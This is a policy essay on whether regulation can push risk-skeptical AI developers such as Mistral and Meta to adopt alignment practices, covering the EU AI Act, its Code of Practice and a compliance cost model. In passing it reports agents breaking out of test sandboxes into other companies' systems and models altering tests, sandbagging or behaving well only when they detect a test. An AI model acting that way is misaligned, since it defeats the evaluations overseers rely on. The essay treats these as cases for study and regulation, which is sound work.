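# Can regulation make AI developers adopt alignment practices their leaders do not believe in?

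## What a rule can and cannot demand of a developer that doubts the risk

Alignment is the branch of AI research concerned with making a model do what its developer intends and keeping it open to correction, which is a separate problem from making it capable. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well against examples, human ratings or automatic checks. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model can score well without doing what the developer wants. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write good code or to alter the tests. Both habits score well, and the developer cannot simply inspect the numbers inside the model to see which one it has learned.

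Most failures of this kind are small. They get bigger with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an episode discussed in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month the developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had three times got online from inside a test and entered systems that a real organisation was using.

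Catastrophic misalignment is the same failure on the scale of a disaster. The worry is that a system better than people at planning and hacking could end up with a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable enough system would tend to hide the difference during testing and resist correction afterwards. The result would be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, modify or shut down the system. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely this is.

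Alignment practices include testing a model for deception, training against deception, and holding back a release that fails the tests. They take money and time, and a large part of their benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. A risk-skeptical developer, one whose leaders reject or heavily discount that chance, sees little benefit in this work, but governments may still want it done.

### Who doubts the risk, and why

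Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He argues that today's language models are the wrong kind of machine to take over anything. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of an event where he spoke, records two of his complaints: that these models spend the same computation on an easy question as on a hard one, and that they cannot think at length. Models that reason for a long time before answering have since weakened both complaints. LeCun expects human-level AI to come from other designs, with objectives and guardrails built in, and he compares the danger to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation made safe.

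In 2026, Yann LeCun slightly raised his assessment of AI's capabilities but did not change his view of the risk. *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him telling Axios in May that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". By 12 October, when he spoke in Seoul, he made an exception for mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He still called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman ruler could not suddenly emerge. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

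LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents either. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed. This is a weaker rebuttal than he intends, because an agent that completes its task by breaking into another company has followed its instructions in a way nobody wanted, which is the problem alignment researchers study. He is right, though, that a sound sandbox would have stopped the break-in.

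Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, mostly attacks the people who warn about AI risk. In 2024 he described his rivals' fascination with AI that surpasses humans as "very religious", according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026 he said that extreme risks "are still science fiction" and that talk of them was largely a deliberate diversion. He argued in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the real near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies talking about extinction are the best placed to exert it. By late September he was calling the American safety debate a cover for competitors' "negligence". Yet in the same interview, which Constantin summarises, he accepted that agents with many tools do things nobody expects and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral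 supplies its customers with such monitoring and has no plans to slow down. In October he again played down apocalyptic risks and promised to catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, is harder to classify. In his Meta essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls the usual view of alignment "fundamentally flawed" because people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody. He would rather give each person an agent aligned to that person's goals and let the agents check one another, as competitors do in a market. He also acknowledges the risk of losing control, since a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's computing power might come to outweigh everyone else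 combined. His remedy is to keep the large majority of computing power working on goals that people set.

The essay claims that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This is the weak step in its argument, because users can see whether an agent books the right flight but not how it would behave in a rare, high-stakes situation or when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

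In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for "pacing" AI development, but Zuckerberg did not join them (Yank-Jacobs, *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, 2026). He said in an interview that he saw no need for industry-wide coordination and "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He wrote in a post that customers will not use agents that ignore their wishes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also mentioned the "significant liability" that developers face, and said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

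The three men doubt different things, so they would object to different rules. Neither LeCun nor Mensch should object to a duty to contain agents properly. Zuckerberg would object strongly to a duty to hold back a model, since he writes that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could make the country lose its lead.

### Four kinds of rule

A legislator who wants alignment practice from such firms has four broad instruments.

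One kind of rule requires developers to use a specific technique. Such rules are rare in AI, and most don't concern alignment. The European Union's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice has one in its copyright chapter. Developers that sign the code must make the web crawlers that collect their training data obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors may not open. An alignment version would require developers to use a named procedure to train every model against deception.

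An outcome rule sets a test result that the model must reach and lets the firm choose the method. China's standard for generative AI services, for example, sets pass rates for a model's answers to a bank of questions.

A plan-and-disclose rule requires a firm to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, but does not dictate what the plan contains. The leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework in which they state which severe risks they test for, what results would trigger action, and what action they would take.

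The strictest rule is prior approval, which bars a firm from releasing a product until a public authority has cleared it, as with new medicines. Bills in the US Congress would require this for the most capable AI models.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mixes these instruments. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added a separate regime for general-purpose models (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The regime has two tiers. The first requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they count as systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most capable ones (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). The second tier requires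 providers of systemic-risk models to also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Act says little about how to do this, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. A signatory writes a safety framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, runs evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", opens the model to independent evaluators and keeps it off the market if the risk exceeds the criteria. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days. Meta refused to sign the Code, which is optional, but remained bound by the Act's second-tier duties.

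For a signatory, then, the second tier is close to a plan-and-disclose rule with a regulator as the main reader.

### What the unconvinced firm would choose

Suppose a rule of any of these kinds is in force and the firm's leaders think the risk it addresses is imaginary. They have three options. Full compliance costs C. Compliance on paper, which means producing the documents or scores that the rule asks for without changing the decisions behind them, costs a smaller amount c, and the regulator detects and punishes it with probability q. Refusal costs nothing up front, and the regulator punishes it with probability p. Let S be the total sanction, including fines, lost sales and legal fees, and let it be the same in both cases. A firm that cares only about expected cost complies in full when

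C < c + qS and C < pS.

Both conditions must hold. Take C = 100, c = 5, S = 1000, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05.

| Option | Expected cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | C | 100 |
| Compliance on paper | c + qS | 5 + 50 = 55 |
| Refusal | pS | 500 |

Refusing to comply would be a very bad choice for the firm, so it will comply only on paper. This is its cheapest option until q, the probability of being caught, exceeds (C − c)/S, which is 9.5%. Here C is the cost of real compliance, c is the cost of paper compliance, and S is the penalty for being caught.

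Raising p from 50% to certainty would look tough but would not change this result, because it only doubles the expected penalty for an option the firm had already rejected. A larger sanction helps, but if the detection rate q stays at 5%, S must rise from 1000 to more than 1900 before full compliance becomes the firm's cheapest option. q matters most, and it depends on whether the regulator employs people who can tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents well takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. That would keep q low for the duties at issue.

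Suppose the leaders of a second firm in the model do fear a catastrophe, and value the lower chance of one at 50. Full compliance then has a net cost of 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than the 55 that paper compliance costs under the same weak enforcement. The firm would comply fully if its leaders valued the lower risk at anything above 45. When leaders doubt the risk, the regulator has to make up for the missing belief with better detection or larger fines.

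Zuckerberg's argument from commercial incentive amounts to saying that customers already pay for alignment, so C is small or even negative. That is plausible for behaviour customers notice, but much less so for searching for deception that never shows up in ordinary use, or for shelving a model that would have sold well. The Muse delay supports his argument, though the account of it is his own. However, the headline of Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, also reports that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier.

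The calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice. The engineers who run the evaluations may take the risk seriously even when their chief executive does not, and a legal duty gives them grounds to ask for time and computing power that their arguments about the risk would not have won. They can also expose sham compliance, which raises q. Insiders can draw public attention even to firms whose leaders profess concern. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", his resignation set off weeks of public argument. If customers or investors care, the damage to a firm's reputation also makes getting caught much worse than the fine alone.

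Other omissions help the firm. It can try to change the rule, as European developers did when they campaigned against duties on frontier models, and lobbying may cost less than any line in the table. It can also leave. If the market is worth only 80 to the firm, raising q to 10% makes it withdraw rather than comply fully at 100, so the regulator loses a product and gains no safety work. Leaving is a weaker threat in a market as large as the EU or the United States than in a small country, which is one reason to watch those two.

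### When the experts disagree

One objection, separate from enforcement, is that a law cannot sensibly mandate a technique when experts disagree about whether it works.

AI researchers and executives disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried, but LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). LeCun thinks developers can fine-tune present models (train them a little further) so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that later systems will need a different design altogether. Zuckerberg thinks most labs are aligning their models to the wrong thing. A legislator who required one method now might force every firm to spend resources on something useless, and would make that method harder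 to drop once a better one came along. The requirement would also give a sceptical firm a respectable reason to fight the law in court.

This objection is strong against rules that require particular techniques, and it probably explains why AI law contains so few of them. Outcome rules and plan-and-disclose rules do not depend on experts agreeing about techniques. An outcome rule needs consensus about what counts as failure, and a firm that trusts sandboxes may pass by using them while its rival passes through training. A plan-and-disclose rule needs even less agreement, since the regulator only has to compare what the firm wrote with what it did. Neither kind of rule ties firms to current science. The EU Code's evaluation standard changes with the field, and signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months, as Kyrychenko and colleagues set out. This reply is weaker for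 prior approval, because an authority that approves models needs a standard for doing so, and the experts' disagreement extends to that standard.

An outcome rule can cover only what somebody can test. It is fairly simple to check whether a chatbot answers forbidden questions, but there is no accepted test for whether a model would resist shutdown in a situation that has never arisen. Firms also work towards the score, and a model that behaves well only when tested can score highly. Researchers call a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". When that tendency is strong, a pass is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use, and the firm may not know that it complies only on paper.

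A plan-and-disclose rule lets the developer decide what the plan says. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the AI Act's reliance on providers' discretion could dilute the constraints on agents, and this problem is greatest at a firm that doubts the risk. Its leaders can write in good faith that they consider loss of control remote, set the threshold for action so high that no foreseeable model will cross it, publish the document and follow it to the letter. Meta's new governance arrangement shows how much depends on who writes the criteria. Its board is to approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them, at a company that defines alignment as helping each user reach that user's own goals. In terms of the cost model, a firm that writes a thin plan has brought C down almost to c. It complies in full, so the regulator has no breach to punish, however high q is.

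## European developers' campaign against duties on frontier models

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in 2021, sorted AI by what people use it for, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no fixed use and did not fit. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore added duties for developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many purposes. (The final Act calls them general-purpose models.)

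According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Parliament's text would have required developers to show that they had done everything they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and limit their environmental impact. Developers would also have had to test their models with independent experts and ensure an appropriate level of "corrigibility", a model's openness to correction. The same duties would have applied regardless of size, to a start-up's first foundation model as well as to OpenAI's GPT-4.

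### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three-country paper

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Little more than two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reported that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put Cédric O in charge of EU relations. In 2022, while he was France's secretary of state for digital affairs, O had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". He still had influence with President Macron after leaving office. With the chair of Airbus and a venture investor, he launched an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness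 and technological sovereignty".

Aleph Alpha, a German developer, lobbied the German government. Between June and November 2023 it had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat. In lobbying papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should cover applications of AI, not models. The German government adopted this argument.

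In mid-November France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page position paper. The three governments argued that AI's risks come from how people use it, so the law should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only mandatory element was the model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits, including details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A public body might check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches, sanctions could be introduced, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

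In the cost model above, this sets the sanction S at zero for an unspecified number of years. A developer that doubted the risk would have had no financial reason to do more than fill in the card, and little reason to fill it in carefully.

The paper also contradicted an agreement from an earlier round of talks, in which negotiators had settled on tiers, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. The three governments now opposed any "two-tier approach". "This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told Euractiv (2023), which had already reported that the dispute was endangering the entire law. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be remembered as a historic failure.

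### What the campaign changed

Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. They kept binding duties on models but sorted the models into two tiers by the computing power used to train them. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk, and its developer takes on the second tier of duties. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

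Computing power is a crude measure of capability because better methods get more out of the same number of operations. But a developer can calculate the figure before training starts and has little room to argue about it afterwards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same measure weeks earlier, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

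| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Main duty | Reduce risks, check data, test with outside experts | Publish a model card | Documentation for most; evaluation and risk reduction above the line |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

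The developers won a good deal compared with Parliament's draft. The final Act dropped most of the draft's binding obligations for models below the threshold, including the checks on fundamental rights. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model worldwide above the threshold, GPT-4, so the second tier of obligations applied to no European developer. Arthur Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine".

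The gain looks much smaller when compared with the tiers that negotiators had agreed before November. The three-country paper did not win its two main demands, an end to tiers and a delay in sanctions. The duties that survived for the largest models are the ones closest to alignment practice, because they require a developer to test for severe risks and act on the results, and the campaign mostly changed which developers had to do this work.

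It is harder to establish how much of the change Mistral and Aleph Alpha caused. The American companies also lobbied hard. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day, and 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. But the two start-ups had unusual access to the French and German governments. The founder of another French start-up, Dust, dined at the Élysée alongside Mistral and wrote afterwards that he had told the state something one week and heard it announced the next. In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly said that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position to weaken the bill, PYMNTS reported.

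### The developers' case and the replies

The argument for regulating uses has merit because the same model can write birthday poems and rank job applicants, and only the second use can deny somebody a job. A rule about hiring software also continues to apply when engineers change how they build it.

Critics replied that some faults are in the model before anybody uses it. Corporate Europe Observatory gave the example of bias that a model picks up from its training data and passes on to every product built on it. A small company that rents a model cannot inspect the training data or repeat the developer's tests, so a law that covers only uses would put the duty on the party least able to fulfil it. The Commission has since had to deal with a version of this problem, because some companies that build on general-purpose models depend on the developer for information they need to comply. It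 opened a complaints channel for such downstream companies on 31 July 2026 (McCann FitzGerald, *AI Act Round-Up*, 2026).

The argument for regulating uses rather than models is weakest for misalignment. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive its testers, that tendency is present in every use of the model. Harm can also occur before there is any use to regulate, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

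The argument about cost is better. A team that looks for deception in a model costs roughly the same whether the model earns ten million euros or ten billion, so the expense burdens small developers most. In an April 2026 playbook of policy proposals for European AI, Mistral still complained that duplicate reporting puts a disproportionate burden on smaller firms, and it asked for a single reporting portal and clearer systemic-risk thresholds.

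But a threshold is the obvious remedy for fixed costs, and the three governments rejected one in 2023. According to The Decoder, they worried that a code binding only the large, mostly American providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones and drive away their customers. That worry is coherent, but it implies that customers value safety duties, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such duties would cripple the firms subject to them.

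The third argument, that Europe needs its own suppliers, has gained force since 2023. In May 2026 European institutions were largely shut out of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reports that Mensch told a National Assembly hearing France could not let Mythos scan its military's source code, because this would create "an irreparable dependency". In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, within days of its public release. A European bank that relied on such a model would have had no say in that decision.

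It does not follow that Europe should exempt its own developers from safety work. The Act binds any company that places a model on the European market, so OpenAI and Google have the same duties there as Mistral. The remaining handicap is size, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. In 2024 critics also questioned Mistral's independence. Two months after the December deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would help train and distribute its models. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the partnership had been in preparation during the negotiations, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. The timing alone does not prove that it had. Mistral is in a different position today, having trained its latest flagship model in its own European data centres.

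### The request for a two-year delay

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models were due to apply from 2 August 2025. On 3 July, more than 45 organisations, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to suspend parts of the Act for two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025). The request covered both these duties and the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment or medical devices. The signatories wanted practical standards and guidance in place before the rules applied. Their letter, quoted by Silicon Canals, said a pause would show that Europe put "regulatory quality over speed".

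The developers had a point about readiness, since the Commission had still not published the Code of Practice a month before the duties were due to take effect. The Commission nevertheless refused to delay them. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the next day, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

The Code came out a week later. Mistral signed it that summer, while Meta refused. Mistral had just asked for two years' delay, and it need not have changed its mind about the duties to sign. The Act's duties applied with or without a signature. Signing gave Mistral an accepted way to show that it met them. Otherwise, it would have had to devise another way and defend it to the AI Office alone. Once the Commission had ruled out delay, signing was probably the easier option even for a developer that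 thought the duties pointless.

A year later the companies got part of what they had asked for. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers did not postpone the duties on frontier models. The amendments concentrated enforcement for general-purpose models in the AI Office, whose powers to enforce those duties began on schedule on 2 August 2026, as McCann FitzGerald explains. Europe now enforces its rules on models while many of its rules on uses are delayed, which is close to the reverse of what the developers argued for in 2023.

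The French government has also shifted its position. In 2023 it held that the risk did not lie in the models, but on 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". The call has no legal force and builds on existing frameworks.

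### What Mistral has written about loss of control

Mistral had published no safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence. The public therefore had no document stating which results would lead the company to withhold a model or how it would test for loss of control.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and other developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes Mistral among the companies that had promised a framework but not yet published one.

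The Code of Practice requires more on paper. Signatories with a systemic-risk model must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But they only have to publish a summary of their framework if doing so helps reduce the risk, so Mistral may have a framework covering loss of control that only the AI Office has read. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the binding rule worked any better than the voluntary promise, which failed.

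All this depends on Mistral having a model above the computing threshold, and it almost certainly does now. Mistral trained Mistral Large 4, launched in October 2026, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. Suppose each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, around 40% of its rated speed. The cluster would then reach the threshold after

10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 10^15) ≈ 2.6 million seconds,

or about 30 days. Developers usually train a flagship for longer than that. The line that spared every European developer in early 2024 would then no longer spare the one that campaigned hardest.

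Mistral tested Mistral Large 4 before releasing its weights, which let anyone run a copy of the model. For several weeks, it had cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities probe a version with fewer restrictions. It also advertises how seldom the model refuses. On a test that involves reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it, Mistral Large 4 scores 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they decline the task. This is a reasonable selling point, since defenders do need to reproduce vulnerabilities. But it concerns misuse, which is a different problem from a model escaping its operators' control. Mistral released the weights at the end of October. A developer cannot recall or correct copies that other people run on their own machines, so any testing of an open model for loss of control has to come before release.

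### Doubt about the risk and commercial interest

Much of the evidence that Mistral's leaders doubt the risk comes from Mensch's own statements. Besides calling extreme risks science fiction, he described the discussion around Mythos as "fear-mongering" in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine developers, with 0.33 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, and called it "the most dismissive of frontier AI risk". The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the score partly reflects the fact that Mistral did not return its questionnaire. The judgement that Mistral is dismissive is easier to accept because it rests on public statements.

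Those statements also serve the company, because a developer that hopes to catch up with richer rivals gains if governments regard the rivals' warnings as self-serving. Constantin reports that in September, when Mensch called the American safety debate a cover for negligence, he also said that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would close much of the gap. He may well believe all of it, but his public statements cannot settle whether he does, because he would have reason to say the same things if he privately feared a catastrophe.

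The companies' conduct is better evidence of why they objected. A firm that thinks safety duties are useless should keep objecting, though perhaps less loudly, when they apply only to its competitors, whereas a firm that objects to the cost should stop. Mensch and Andrulis said they were content with the Act as soon as the threshold put their models outside the second tier, and Mistral asked for a delay in 2025 as it was growing towards that tier. The 2025 request also suggests a commercial motive because it covered the rules on uses. Companies that sincerely believed the law should govern uses had no principled reason to suspend those rules, although missing standards gave them a practical one. Airbus and ASML, which signed alongside Mistral, are not known for any position on misaligned AI. O's change of mind between his time in office and his time at Mistral also fits commercial interest,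 since his shares in the company had earned him €23 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

The lobbying record is therefore mainly evidence of commercial interest. The missing safety framework is more ambiguous, since neither a small company short of staff nor a company that thinks the exercise is pointless would write one.

Simpler forms and a single portal, as Mistral proposes, would help a developer that objects only to the cost of paperwork. In the cost model, though, they would do little to change whether a developer that doubts the practices complies fully or only on paper. That choice depends on the difference in cost between the two, and simpler paperwork lowers both costs by about the same amount.

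## Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice

Whether a developer signed the Code of Practice is a poor guide to what its leaders believe about AI risk. Mistral signed, although its chief executive calls extreme risks science fiction. Aleph Alpha also signed, after lobbying against any duties on models. Meta refused, even though Mark Zuckerberg accepts that people could lose control of AI. Signing mainly determines how a developer will show the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act.

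### What a signatory has to do

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the safety chapter as ten commitments. Together they describe a procedure that a developer completes before each release and repeats when something important changes.

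A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines the risk tiers it will measure its models against and describes the safeguards it would add at each tier. It also has to forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

Next, the developer identifies the model's risks. It must search for risks itself, but it always has to include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Samwald and colleagues list misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes of loss of control. The developer then writes scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

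Evaluation is the most demanding step. Engineers must try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Evaluators need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and, where it exists, the model's written reasoning. Samwald and colleagues consider at least twenty working days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already passed, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

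The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then compares the model with its tiers, leaving a margin for anything the tests missed. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, reassess the model and, if necessary, keep it off the market in the meantime. The developer chooses the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest filtering the training data, monitoring outputs, training the model to refuse some requests and releasing it first to vetted users.

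Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. In it, the developer explains why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. After release, the developer reports serious incidents within fixed periods, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. If a model copies itself out of the developer's systems, the developer must report it within five days.

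A risk-skeptical signatory could not leave out loss of control. It must define measurable capability tiers for each compulsory risk, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It could still set that tier far beyond the model's current abilities, but it would have to justify the choice to the AI Office and hand over random samples from its tests, which make superficial work easier to spot. In the cost model, signing raises q, the chance that the regulator detects compliance that exists only on paper, if someone competent reads the reports.

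### What a signature is worth in law

Sources differ on what a developer gets for signing. Kroet wrote in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign "are expected to be compliant with the Act". In its strong legal form, this is a presumption of conformity, which means the authority has to treat a company as compliant until it finds evidence that it isn't.

Signing the Code does not create such a presumption. Under *Article 53*, as reproduced by the European Commission, developers may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request), but only compliance with a harmonised standard creates the presumption. Article 55, which covers systemic-risk models, repeats the rule, as does the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Samwald and colleagues also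 write in the Code's opening lines that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

Signing the Code has practical benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on checking whether signatories do what they promised in the Code. The Commission also promised that until August 2026 it would not fault signatories for violating the Act if they had not yet fully implemented the Code. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take a developer's commitments under a code into account, though the Act does not specify whether they should lower or raise the fine.

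### Kaplan's two reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. He wrote that it introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he didn't name any of those measures. In a longer extract quoted by TipRanks, he also cited a letter in which Mistral, Airbus and other organisations had asked for a two-year delay. CCIA Europe, a trade association to which Meta belongs, also complained that the Code placed a disproportionate burden on developers.

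The complaint about uncertainty had some basis at the time. IAPP noted that the Code was supposed to come out in May. When Kaplan posted, the member states had not yet endorsed it, and the Commission was publishing its guidance on the rules only that day. The recital that Mishcon de Reya quotes also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union", and it was unclear how this would affect a company that had not signed. Much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", so a signatory cannot be sure what kind of evaluation will satisfy the Code next year.

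Refusing to sign removes very little of this uncertainty, because the vaguest phrases come from the Act itself. Article 55 requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and a developer outside the Code has to meet those requirements without an agreed text to cite. Had Meta signed, it could also have withdrawn at any time.

A better version of Kaplan's argument is that a precise promise is easier to break than a vague duty. A developer that reports a stolen model after seven days has clearly missed the Code's five-day limit, but it may still have acted "without undue delay", as the Act requires. This is a good commercial reason not to sign the Code. But it is odd to call it a complaint about uncertainty, because the developer benefits from the Act's vagueness.

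The Commission answered Kaplan's second complaint by saying that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps developers meet the ones they already have. This is formally correct, since nobody has to sign, but it doesn't address whether signatories promise more than the Act requires, which they do in several places. The table compares the Code with Article 55 as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

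| Subject | Article 55 | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders before release | Not mentioned | Required, with two exceptions |
| Access for outside evaluators after release | Not mentioned | Free access, with no retaliation for publishing findings |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Company culture | Not mentioned | Promote a "healthy risk culture" and let staff challenge decisions |
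| Publication | Not mentioned | Publish summaries where this is needed to assess or reduce risk |

Kaplan was right that the Code contains measures that are not in Article 55. One of the Act's recitals does mention independent testing, but only "as appropriate". Still, "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration. Most of the safety chapter explains how to fulfil the Act's duties for systemic-risk models, and a developer probably couldn't assess the risk of losing control of a model without something like scenarios and tiers. Kaplan's case is strongest for the measures on culture and publication, which are also among the cheapest to adopt.

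Meta also did not have to reject the whole Code, because developers may sign single chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. If Meta had objected only to the safety measures, it could have signed the chapters on transparency and copyright. It signed none of the chapters, so its objection was probably broader. Kaplan opened by saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

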